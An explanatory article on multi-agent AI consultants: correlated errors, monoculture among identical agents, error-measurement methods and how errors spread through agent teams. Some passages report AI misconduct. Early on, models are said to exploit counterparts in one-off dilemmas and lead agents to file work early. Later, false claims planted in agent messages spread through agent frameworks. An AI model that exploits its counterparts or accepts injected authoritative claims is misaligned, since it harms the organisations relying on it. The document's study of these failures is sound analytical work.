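Lead agents also filed their work before replies had arrived, more often in larger teams, because the systems could not tell a slow reply from a deadlock. The researchers built the scenarios to find faults, so their results don't show how often live systems fail. But the models are recent, and the checks were missing with every one of them.

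An organisation has to add the missing checks outside the conversation. Its software can fetch the original document, compare both sides' records line by line before any payment, and block payments above the ceiling whatever the message contains. The consultants' goodwill is a poor substitute for these checks. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently exploited the other side in one-off dilemmas where each side gains by doing so.

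### When similar agents help, and when they crowd together

The agents discussed so far could send each other messages. Many consultants affect each other but can't communicate, because they belong to companies that have no contact. The result then depends on how alike the consultants are.

Suppose ten freight companies each have a lorry to send across a valley, by the north road or the south road. On either road, a trip takes 30 minutes, plus 3 minutes for every lorry on that road, including the one making the trip. If the lorries split five and five, each trip takes 45 minutes. If the companies use ten identical agents that reason in the same way and all choose north, each trip takes 60 minutes.

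The agreement rate, A, is the chance that two of the lorries, picked at random, are on the same road. A lorry shares its road with 9 × A others on average, so:

average trip = 30 + 3 × (1 + 9A) = 33 + 27A minutes

If all ten agents choose the same road, A is 1 and the average trip takes 60 minutes, as above. If each agent tosses its own coin, A is 0.5 and the average is 46.5 minutes, a minute and a half longer than with a perfect split, though eight or more lorries still end up on one road about one day in nine. If every agent leans towards north and picks it 90% of the time, A is 0.82 and the average is 55 minutes. Even a shared leaning therefore adds about 10 minutes to the average for a perfect split, compared with 15 for identical reasoning.

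Experience may not help agents avoid overloads. If all ten agents read that the north road was jammed yesterday, all ten may take the south road today. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that agents that draw the same conclusions from the same history move together and overload whatever they share, whereas independent random choices produce overloads at a predictable rate.

Similarity between the agents is useful when the companies need to make the same choice. If two companies must pick a depot for swapping trailers and cannot communicate, identical agents will probably choose the same one.

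Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They put 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world, to 16 models and 301 people. Some only had to give an answer, while others earned a reward for either matching an unseen partner or differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Partners | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
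|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models understood the task. When they had to differ, they wrote mostly about choosing something obscure, but two copies often chose the same obscure thing. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. When they should have differed, DeepSeek-R1 matched its copy 11% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. These percentages don't apply to the two roads, where even coin tosses match half the time, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The contrast probably does apply, since *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found it in a different set of games.

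*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting at the same time without communication can fail to converge on a shared target, and can also fail to divide up contested ones. It proposes that agents reason from the scene in front of them instead of trying to predict each other.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that identical agents can stay identical as they learn, even in games where players do best by acting differently. The proof covers agents that learn by adjusting their parameters, a little at a time, in whatever direction raises their reward. Two agents with the same starting parameters and the same rewards make the same adjustment at every step, so they remain identical. They end up choosing at random with the same odds, even though both would do better if one always took the first option and the other always took the second. The researchers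 call this loss the Price of Monoculture. They also show that the agents must differ by more than a certain threshold to avoid this outcome, so using a slightly different version of the same model may not be enough.

In the freight example, this trap is the coin toss, which delays each of ten lorries by a minute and a half. If two lorries each need an empty road, it makes them collide half the time. The proof covers agents that learn from their rewards, but many companies rent a model that doesn't change between updates. Their agents could do worse than a coin toss, because a fixed model may not choose at random.

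Testing each agent alone will not reveal any of this. *The Clone Game* shows that agents can each perform perfectly by the usual measures while all behaving the same way.

The remedy is to give the agents a way to make different choices. If one body governs all ten lorries, it can assign the roads. If not, the companies could agree that lorries with odd registration numbers go north and those with even numbers go south. Failing that, each company can use ordinary software to pick a road at random, since language models are poor at choosing randomly. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 3% for two different models. Using different models also helps, but only if the companies know which models their competitors use.

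The last table gives a structure to try first for each kind of work, and a sign that would justify changing it.

| Kind of work | Structure to try first | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that each depend on the last, such as planning one delivery | One agent | It follows a single line of enquiry or forgets a fact it found earlier |
| Work that splits into separate parts, such as analysing a company | A central agent that delegates and checks | Sub-tasks omit limits from the original request, or the checker approves everything |
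| Searching widely across many sources | Peers | A correct minority view disappears, or estimates drift to the midpoint |
| A second opinion on a short question with a checkable answer | Separate agents, with a final step that compares their answers | The combined answer contradicts itself, or the agents share a wrong answer |
| Dealing with another organisation | Negotiating agents, with checks outside the conversation | The two sides' records differ, or an agent reports a document missing without having asked for it |
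| Settling on a common code or format | Similar agents, tested at the size of the real group | The choice changes as the group grows |
| Sharing limited capacity, such as roads | A dispatcher, or an agreed rule or separate coin tosses if nobody governs all the agents | Everyone crowds onto one option, then onto the other |

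## Measuring whether consultants make the same mistakes

A second opinion helps only if the second consultant gets different cases wrong. An organisation can measure whether the two consultants' mistakes differ, using methods that engineers developed for pumps and valves and later for computer programs.

### Spare pumps and spare programs

Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps and needs only one to work. Each pump fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time. But the same flood or botched repair can disable both. The beta-factor model represents this with one number, β, the share of each component's failures caused by something that disables the whole group. If β is 10%, a common cause disables both pumps 0.1% of the time, and their separate failures coincide a further 0.008% of the time. Both pumps therefore fail together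 about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The nuclear industry led this work, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. In the example of five organisations, a bad update to model A affects only three of the five consultants. The alpha-factor model can represent this because it has a separate probability for each number of simultaneous failures.

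Some engineers hoped that separately written versions of one program would fail independently. Several teams would write the program from the same specification, the versions would run side by side, and a majority vote would pick the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, using programs written by 27 students at two US universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

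Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and the researchers' test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. One program failed 2,297 times and another, from a different university, failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

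About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one small problem. They add that voting may still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently.

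Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is then:

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

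The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose an insurer's consultants get 1% of routine claims wrong and 41% of difficult ones, and one claim in ten is difficult. Each consultant is then wrong on 5% of claims overall. Any two are both wrong on 1.7% of claims, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent, even if they have no model, cloud region or data feed in common. A dependency list cannot show this correlation, because it comes from the difficulty of the claims.

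### Three measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure for AI models takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used it in the largest study so far discussed here, which covered more than 350 models. (They are a different team from the one that compared coordination structures.)

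Chance-corrected similarity also counts the questions that the models got right. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

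Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right and choose the same option on 80% of them. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. The two models agree 14.7 points more than that, out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

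The remaining measure is the correlation between two consultants' residuals, and it works for numbers such as forecasts and ratings. A residual is the difference between a consultant's answer and the correct one. For answers that are simply right or wrong, an assessor can score an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and the correlation is then the error correlation, ρ.

| Measure | What it misses |
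|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | How often both are wrong in the first place |
| Chance-corrected similarity | How often a group will fail, and whether one wrong option is more tempting than the others |
| Correlation of residuals | A bias that never varies and, for right-or-wrong scores, whether the wrong answers match |

A constant bias that consultants share is easy to overlook because correlation doesn't measure it. If two consultants value every house £20,000 too high and their other errors are unrelated, their residuals have zero correlation, even though a bank loses money by lending on either consultant's valuations.

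None of the three measures is the chance that two consultants fail together, which is usually what an organisation wants to know. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate it from each one's error rate, p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two consultants are each wrong 5% of the time and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, they are both wrong in 2.0% of cases. If the organisation replaces the second consultant with a less similar one that is wrong 10% of the time, and ρ drops to 0.26, joint failures rise to 2.2%.

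Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 openly available models. They trained simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. An assessor should therefore report the joint error rate alongside ρ. When errors are rare, the second term of the formula dominates, so lowering ρ may reduce joint errors more than it did in these tests.

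### How many opinions a group is worth

Suppose N consultants each forecast tomorrow's electricity demand and the supplier uses the average. Each forecast's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the N variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

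As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change. The risk floor is therefore ρσ², the error variance that remains however many consultants the supplier adds. If a typical error is 100 megawatts and ρ is 0.4, averaging five forecasts reduces it to 72 megawatts. Five independent forecasts would reduce it to 45. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 63.

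N uncorrelated forecasts would have an average with variance σ²/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated group gives the effective number of independent consultants:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Five consultants whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.4 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9, independent consultants. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no group is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent consultants.

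| Consultants | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Measured values for AI models are mostly in the two right-hand columns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average ρ was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is better than the majority vote overall, but independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

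The effective number of independent models is even lower on other tasks. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that sorted software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Trading may be worse still, since *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) puts three models' share tips at 1.03 independent votes.

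### A vote of five

The effective number describes an average. A majority vote can behave differently, because its accuracy depends on how often at least three of the five consultants are wrong at once.

Suppose each of five consultants is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least three errors is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

In the beta-factor model with β at 30%, 30% of each consultant's failures are common to all five. A shared fault therefore makes all five wrong in 1.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, each is independently wrong about 3.6% of the time, which adds another 0.04 percentage points to the majority's error rate. The majority is wrong in about 1.5% of cases overall, about 13 times as often as if all failures were independent. It is still wrong less often than a single consultant, but nine consultants would do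 hardly better than five.

The insurer's routine and difficult claims give a third result, although the correlation is almost the same as with the shared fault.

| Five consultants, each wrong 5% of the time | ρ | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.12% |
| 30% of failures common to all | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| One claim in ten difficult | 0.30 | 3.3% |

So ρ alone doesn't determine how well a vote works. Under the shared fault, many of the joint errors are cases where all five consultants fail, and each case produces only one wrong majority. With difficult claims, the errors form many groups of three or four, each of which also produces a wrong majority.

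Adding consultants can make their majority vote less accurate. Eckhardt and Lee show that as a group grows, its vote fails on every input that more than half of all possible versions get wrong. If the consultants were wrong on 60% of difficult claims instead of 41%, a vote of five would get 68% of those claims wrong, and a large enough group would get nearly all of them wrong.

Real models also fail together more often than ρ implies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3% or so of questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. An assessor who wants to know how often all the models fail together has to count those cases directly.

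### What tests of real models found

Kim, Garg and colleagues applied their measure to two public collections of exam results. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

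Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found this link between accuracy and similar mistakes in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. Buyers tend to want the most accurate models, so errors can become more similar across the market even when each buyer chooses sensibly.

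On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement this close may indicate a shared component that a supplier hasn't disclosed, which the dependency list could miss.

The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the residuals had a correlation of about 0.65. Five such models would be equivalent to 1.4 independent raters, and if one underrates an applicant, the others probably will too.

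These models date from 2024 or earlier. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Law students and lawyers wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

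The 87% and the 60% on Helm are not directly comparable. The Colombian figure appears to describe all the models that failed on a question, however few, while the Helm figure describes pairs. If the Colombian figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even by chance. When just two models fail and guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular option gets two-thirds of their choices on average.

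The result of the vote is stronger evidence. With these accuracies, 15 independent models would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, but the vote was right only 84.3% of the time. Weak models can also make a vote less accurate than its best member, and the weakest model here was right only 57.7% of the time. But the 98% estimate already includes the weak models, so they alone cannot explain the gap.

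Manrique and colleagues also found that Claude Opus gave answers more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet, which comes from the same supplier as Opus. They concluded that ability matters more than supplier. But they measured similarity by plain agreement, which makes any two accurate models look alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues corrected for this and found that ability and supplier both matter.

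AI consultants also advise on questions with no established correct answer. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that researchers led from Esade Business School in Barcelona put workplace dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma had two options, such as using technology to automate jobs or to help the people who do them. The researchers expected the choice to vary with the company's circumstances. Instead, the models usually clustered on the same fashionable option, a tendency the researchers named "trendslop". In many cases, rewording the request or asking for pros and cons made little difference.

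The details of the case had worryingly little influence on the models' recommendations. Their agreement isn't error correlation, because nobody can say that helping employees is the wrong answer for every company. But a company that gets the same recommendation from three models may have learned what is popular in management writing, and its competitors will probably get that recommendation too.

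### Flawed questions and tempting wrong answers

These figures may partly reflect flaws in the exams. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 37 models on an exam with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

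Bradley considers such cases exceptional. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than guessing would explain. Each pair had at least 994 shared errors, so a few bad questions cannot account for the pattern. But the seven cases suggest that when nearly every model makes the same mistake, the assessor should check the question first.

The Colombian exam had similar problems. Two of its ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. In another, an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

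This problem is harder to see in ratings. A residual is the difference between a consultant's rating and a human rater's, so any error by the rater enters every consultant's residual. If the rater's errors are as large as each consultant's, the residuals will show a correlation of 0.5 even when the consultants' errors are unrelated. The 0.65 for résumés is therefore probably too high. Kohli's figures have a related weakness, because an "error" there meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, who were often divided.

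When one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, models can often make the same mistake even if they choose independently. Suppose the three wrong options on a question draw 70%, 20% and 10% of the wrong answers. Two models that choose separately with these odds will agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), not far below the 60% on Helm. Comparing the 60% with a guessing rate of 33% therefore makes it look like stronger evidence that the models resemble each other than it is.

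For an organisation that relies on a vote, though, it is a real shared failure when consultants choose the same tempting wrong answer. Knight and Leveson point out that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. The reason matters later, when the organisation chooses a remedy, because a different supplier's model won't help if it is prone to the same error.

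Difficulty probably explains less of the overlap in mistakes than one might expect. Kohli simulated independent judges who found the same sentences hard, and the shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of the vote's shortfall on the main data set. Goel and colleagues likewise saw only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and what is hard for people may not be hard for models. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any single percentage from a public exam, but it gives little support for assuming that consultants err independently.

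### Testing one's own consultants

Public exams cannot tell an insurer how its consultants will err on its own claims. The insurer can find out with past cases:

1. Choose cases at random from real work, and add a separate set of rare and difficult ones. Report the two sets separately, because a test full of traps overstates how often the consultants fail together in ordinary use. Prefer cases decided after the models' training ended.

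2. Have two experts settle the correct answer for each case without seeing what the consultants said. Record how often they disagree, since errors in the key will look like shared errors.

3. Run each consultant as the organisation actually uses it, with its tools, documents and instructions. Use several fresh runs per case and keep the date and model version. If there are fixed options, change their order between runs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain answer letters can look like a pattern in errors, and that a shared prompt or random seed can create one too.

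4. Save the full answer as well as whether it was right. Then count how often both consultants were wrong and, among those cases, how often they gave the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two in this way. Two different wrong answers at least warn a reviewer, while two identical ones look like confirmation.

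5. Calculate ρ and the effective number, and test the actual vote or average against the best single consultant. If the group doesn't win, the extra consultants add cost without making the answer more reliable.

6. Check the result against chance. Group the cases by difficulty, shuffle one consultant's errors among the cases in each group, and count the joint errors again. If thousands of shuffles almost never produce as many as the real data, neither coincidence nor the measured difficulty is a likely explanation.

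7. Read every case that all the consultants got wrong. Correct the key where it is at fault, and report the figures before and after.

Suppose the insurer tests two consultants on 1,000 past claims. One is wrong on 50 claims and the other on 60, including 20 that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect only 3 joint errors. The formula gives a ρ of 0.33, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.5 independent consultants. If both consultants give the same wrong answer on 17 of the 20 claims, a rule that sends only disagreements to a human reviewer will miss those 17.

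Joint errors are rare, so measuring them takes many cases. With 100 claims instead of 1,000, the insurer would expect only two joint errors, too few for a useful estimate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran a shuffle test on 46 hard science questions, and one of its comparisons was inconclusive because it had only 12 shared errors. Even if 1,000 cases produce no joint errors, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

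Comparing consultants in different sectors requires another approach, because a bank's loan assessor and a freight company's route planner never answer the same question. An evaluator can give both consultants a task that is part of each one's work, such as reading figures from an invoice. The bank and the freight company can also compare their consultants' daily error rates. If both rates jump on the morning of a model update, the consultants share a fault that testing each on its own cases would not have revealed.

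In live use, the insurer has no correct answers to check against, but it can expose some errors by asking opposite questions. It asks each consultant, in separate sessions, whether a claim falls within the policy and whether it falls outside it. A consultant that says yes to both has contradicted itself, and if two consultants do so on the same claim, they share an error. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors. It misses cases where both consultants are wrong without contradicting themselves, so the insurer also needs to monitor agreement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. The insurer could send a random sample of unanimous answers to a human expert every month, and a larger sample after each model update.

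## Tracing how an error spreads from agent to agent

Testing each consultant alone on past cases shows which mistakes they have in common, but not which ones they pass to each other. To find those, an assessor has to follow individual statements through the group.

Suppose a bank splits a loan assessment among several agents. One agent reads in a local paper that the borrower may lose its largest customer, and reports that the loss is likely. The forecasting agent needs a single figure for next year's sales, so it leaves that customer out and enters €7 million instead of €10 million. By the time the file reaches the agent that writes the recommendation, nothing in it shows that the figure is based on a rumour. That agent sees sales falling by 30% and advises against the loan.

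### How the doubt gets lost

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured this kind of loss with a game of telephone. They gave a 195-word news story about library renovations to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent, a fresh copy of the model that saw only the message. After 100 hand-offs, an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 hand-offs. Names and the main sum of money lasted best, while hedges and quotations soon disappeared. Asking for a final version for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details.

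In a separate test, texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. People rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. The instruction to share the important parts encourages cuts, and few real systems relay a text 100 times. The convergence is still worrying, because a rumour and an audited figure can end up sounding equally certain.

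Doubt can also disappear without any rewording, because agents often pass on a search query, a command or a number in a form, and these formats have room for only one choice. An agent that rates €7 million and €10 million as almost equally likely sends the same figure as one that is sure of €7 million. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a shaky decision arrives in a tidy format and the next agent relies on it too heavily. In the paper's experiments, adding an uncertainty signal to the hand-off reduced overconfidence in every receiving model tested.

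Sending a confidence score with each statement could help limit the spread of errors, but the score has to be accurate and stay attached to the right statement. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a score may be passed on after losing its link to the statement. An "80% sure" about the customer's departure could end up beside the sales forecast. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models' hedging words do not reliably match their internal confidence. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents did better when they exchanged probabilities instead of only decisions, but that the benefit could disappear if the probabilities were biased.

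The last agent's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it has inherited an error. *Lost in Communication* measured uncertainty at both ends of a hand-off in three openly available models and found only a weak correlation between the two, even when the relayed content was fixed. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) explains that the usual methods judge each answer in isolation, so an answer can look confident while resting on a bad input. In the loan example, the last agent may rightly be certain that a 30% fall in sales is bad news, but that certainty does not show whether the 30% figure is correct.

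### Why agents defer to each other

Experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues showed that agents tend to use another agent's message without checking whether it is true.

How a claim is presented affects how far an agent defers to it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in messages within six common software frameworks for agent teams. Plainly stated claims rarely reached the final product, although in the worst setting they did in 47% of runs. Claims that appeared to carry authority reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in about a third to a half of runs in the sixth.

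Apparent agreement works in a similar way. Suppose an agent accepts a claim from one colleague 25% of the time. If three colleagues make the same claim and the agent treats each message as a separate reason to believe it, the chance of acceptance is:

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

An agent might sensibly trust a claim more when three others agree on it, if the three found it independently. If they all copied it from one report, there is still only one piece of evidence. *The Invisible Handshake*, an opinion article from United Nations University, describes the result as an illusion of independent validation. It proposes tagging text that builds on earlier AI output, which would at least let the agent see that the three claims came from the same place.

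### The simplest model of spread

Suppose each wrong message reaches k agents, and each of them accepts it with probability q and passes it on. One wrong agent then leads to kq more on average, those lead to (kq)², and so on. The error tends to grow if kq is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections. When kq is below 1, the expected total number of affected agents, including the first, is:

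1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1 / (1 − kq)

If each message goes to three agents (k = 3) and each accepts an error with probability 0.4 (q = 0.4), kq is 1.2. The tenth round of messages affects about six more agents on average, bringing the total to about 32. If checks cut q to 0.25, kq falls to 0.75 and the expected total is four. Sending each message to two agents instead, with q still at 0.4, would lower kq to 0.8 and the expected total to five. Errors are much harder to control when each message goes to ten agents, because each agent must accept fewer than 10% of errors to keep kq below 1.

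Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Even when kq is 1.2, all three recipients reject the error 22% of the time, and the chance that it eventually dies out is about 56%. So a bank that plants one error and sees it fade learns little about whether the next one will grow.

The model leaves out several features of real teams. These teams are often small, so an error soon runs out of new agents to affect. Messages can travel in loops, and an agent may hear its own claim back from a colleague and treat it as confirmation. Shared notes can preserve an error long after the message that carried it. Repeated exposure makes acceptance more likely, so q is not constant. Some agents also later drop a claim they had accepted.

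### Adding loops and memory

Xie and colleagues include several of these effects. Their dependency graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. In each round, an unaffected agent may accept the error from any affected agent it reads, with probability q for each one. An affected agent drops the error with probability δ, and otherwise keeps repeating it. While few agents are affected, the error grows if:

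qλ > δ

Here λ is the graph's spectral radius (ρ(A) in the paper), which measures how strongly the arrows feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, λ equals k. If agents also forget everything after each round, δ is 1 and the condition becomes kq > 1, as in the simple model.

Memory makes the condition for growth much easier to meet. In the example where checks cut q to 0.25 and seemed to control the error, it still grows if agents remember it and keep repeating it, unless they drop it in more than 75% of rounds.

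To fit the model, the researchers had teams of five agents pass around a random codeword. When every agent could read every other agent, q was 0.37 and λ was 4, so qλ was about 1.5, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. That δ is a poor measure of how well agents correct errors, because a meaningless codeword contains nothing to correct.

The criterion can also miss spread. In a one-way chain, no arrow leads back to an earlier agent, so λ is 0 and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of agents in the chain, because nearly every hand-off passed it on. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. An assessor should use it for groups with loops, and trace an error through a chain step by step.

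In a further experiment, they planted an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions, in teams of three or four agents. Every agent adopted the error in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop it. This is a severe test because agents are built to follow their instructions, so it probably overstates how far a passing remark would spread.

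In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent affected the whole team. An error planted in a worker had to get past the central agent before it could reach any other agent, and it affected only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

### Chains that remove errors, and some facts

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors tended to shrink along chains of agents. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts and an AI judge's assessment, and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content.

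In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last (lower is better). But each model's published average matches the average for one position in the chain, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Part of the improvement may therefore come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

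A separate comparison of model orders helps to distinguish the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. That is about 0.09 lower than when it went first. About 60% of the original fall of 0.15 therefore seems to come from the chain itself, and the rest from the choice of final model.

Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, because of how the agents changed individual claims. From one agent to the next, 35% of claims were corrected and 19% became less wrong, while 21% stayed wrong and 7% got worse. The agents deleted or wrongly changed another 15% that had been right. An answer can therefore get a better hallucination score partly by containing less. A single agent with access to retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain (0.352) but was also more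 accurate (0.815).

### Predicting which teams are vulnerable

An organisation would like to know how far errors will spread without running every possible test. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict this from the behaviour of individual agents. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had an AI judge score how much each agent's input and output changed.

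The REPA model estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, then combines these responses along the workflow. Suppose the forecasting agent's output changes half as much as its input, and the recommendation changes 0.8 times as much as the forecast. Then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the original change reaches the recommendation. If the error can also travel by another route, the model adds that contribution. The full version tracks four kinds of error, including false facts and departures from the source, and accounts for cases where one kind turns into another.

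The researchers tested REPA on three Qwen models and six workflows, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, using questions they had left out of the fitting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that the predictions ranked every condition correctly. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without accounting for the agents in between, reached 0.47.

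REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. The judge also received information about the planted errors, with an instruction to ignore it, which may have made the scores more orderly than a blind judge's. The method looks useful for deciding which workflow to test first, but not for estimating how many loans will go wrong.

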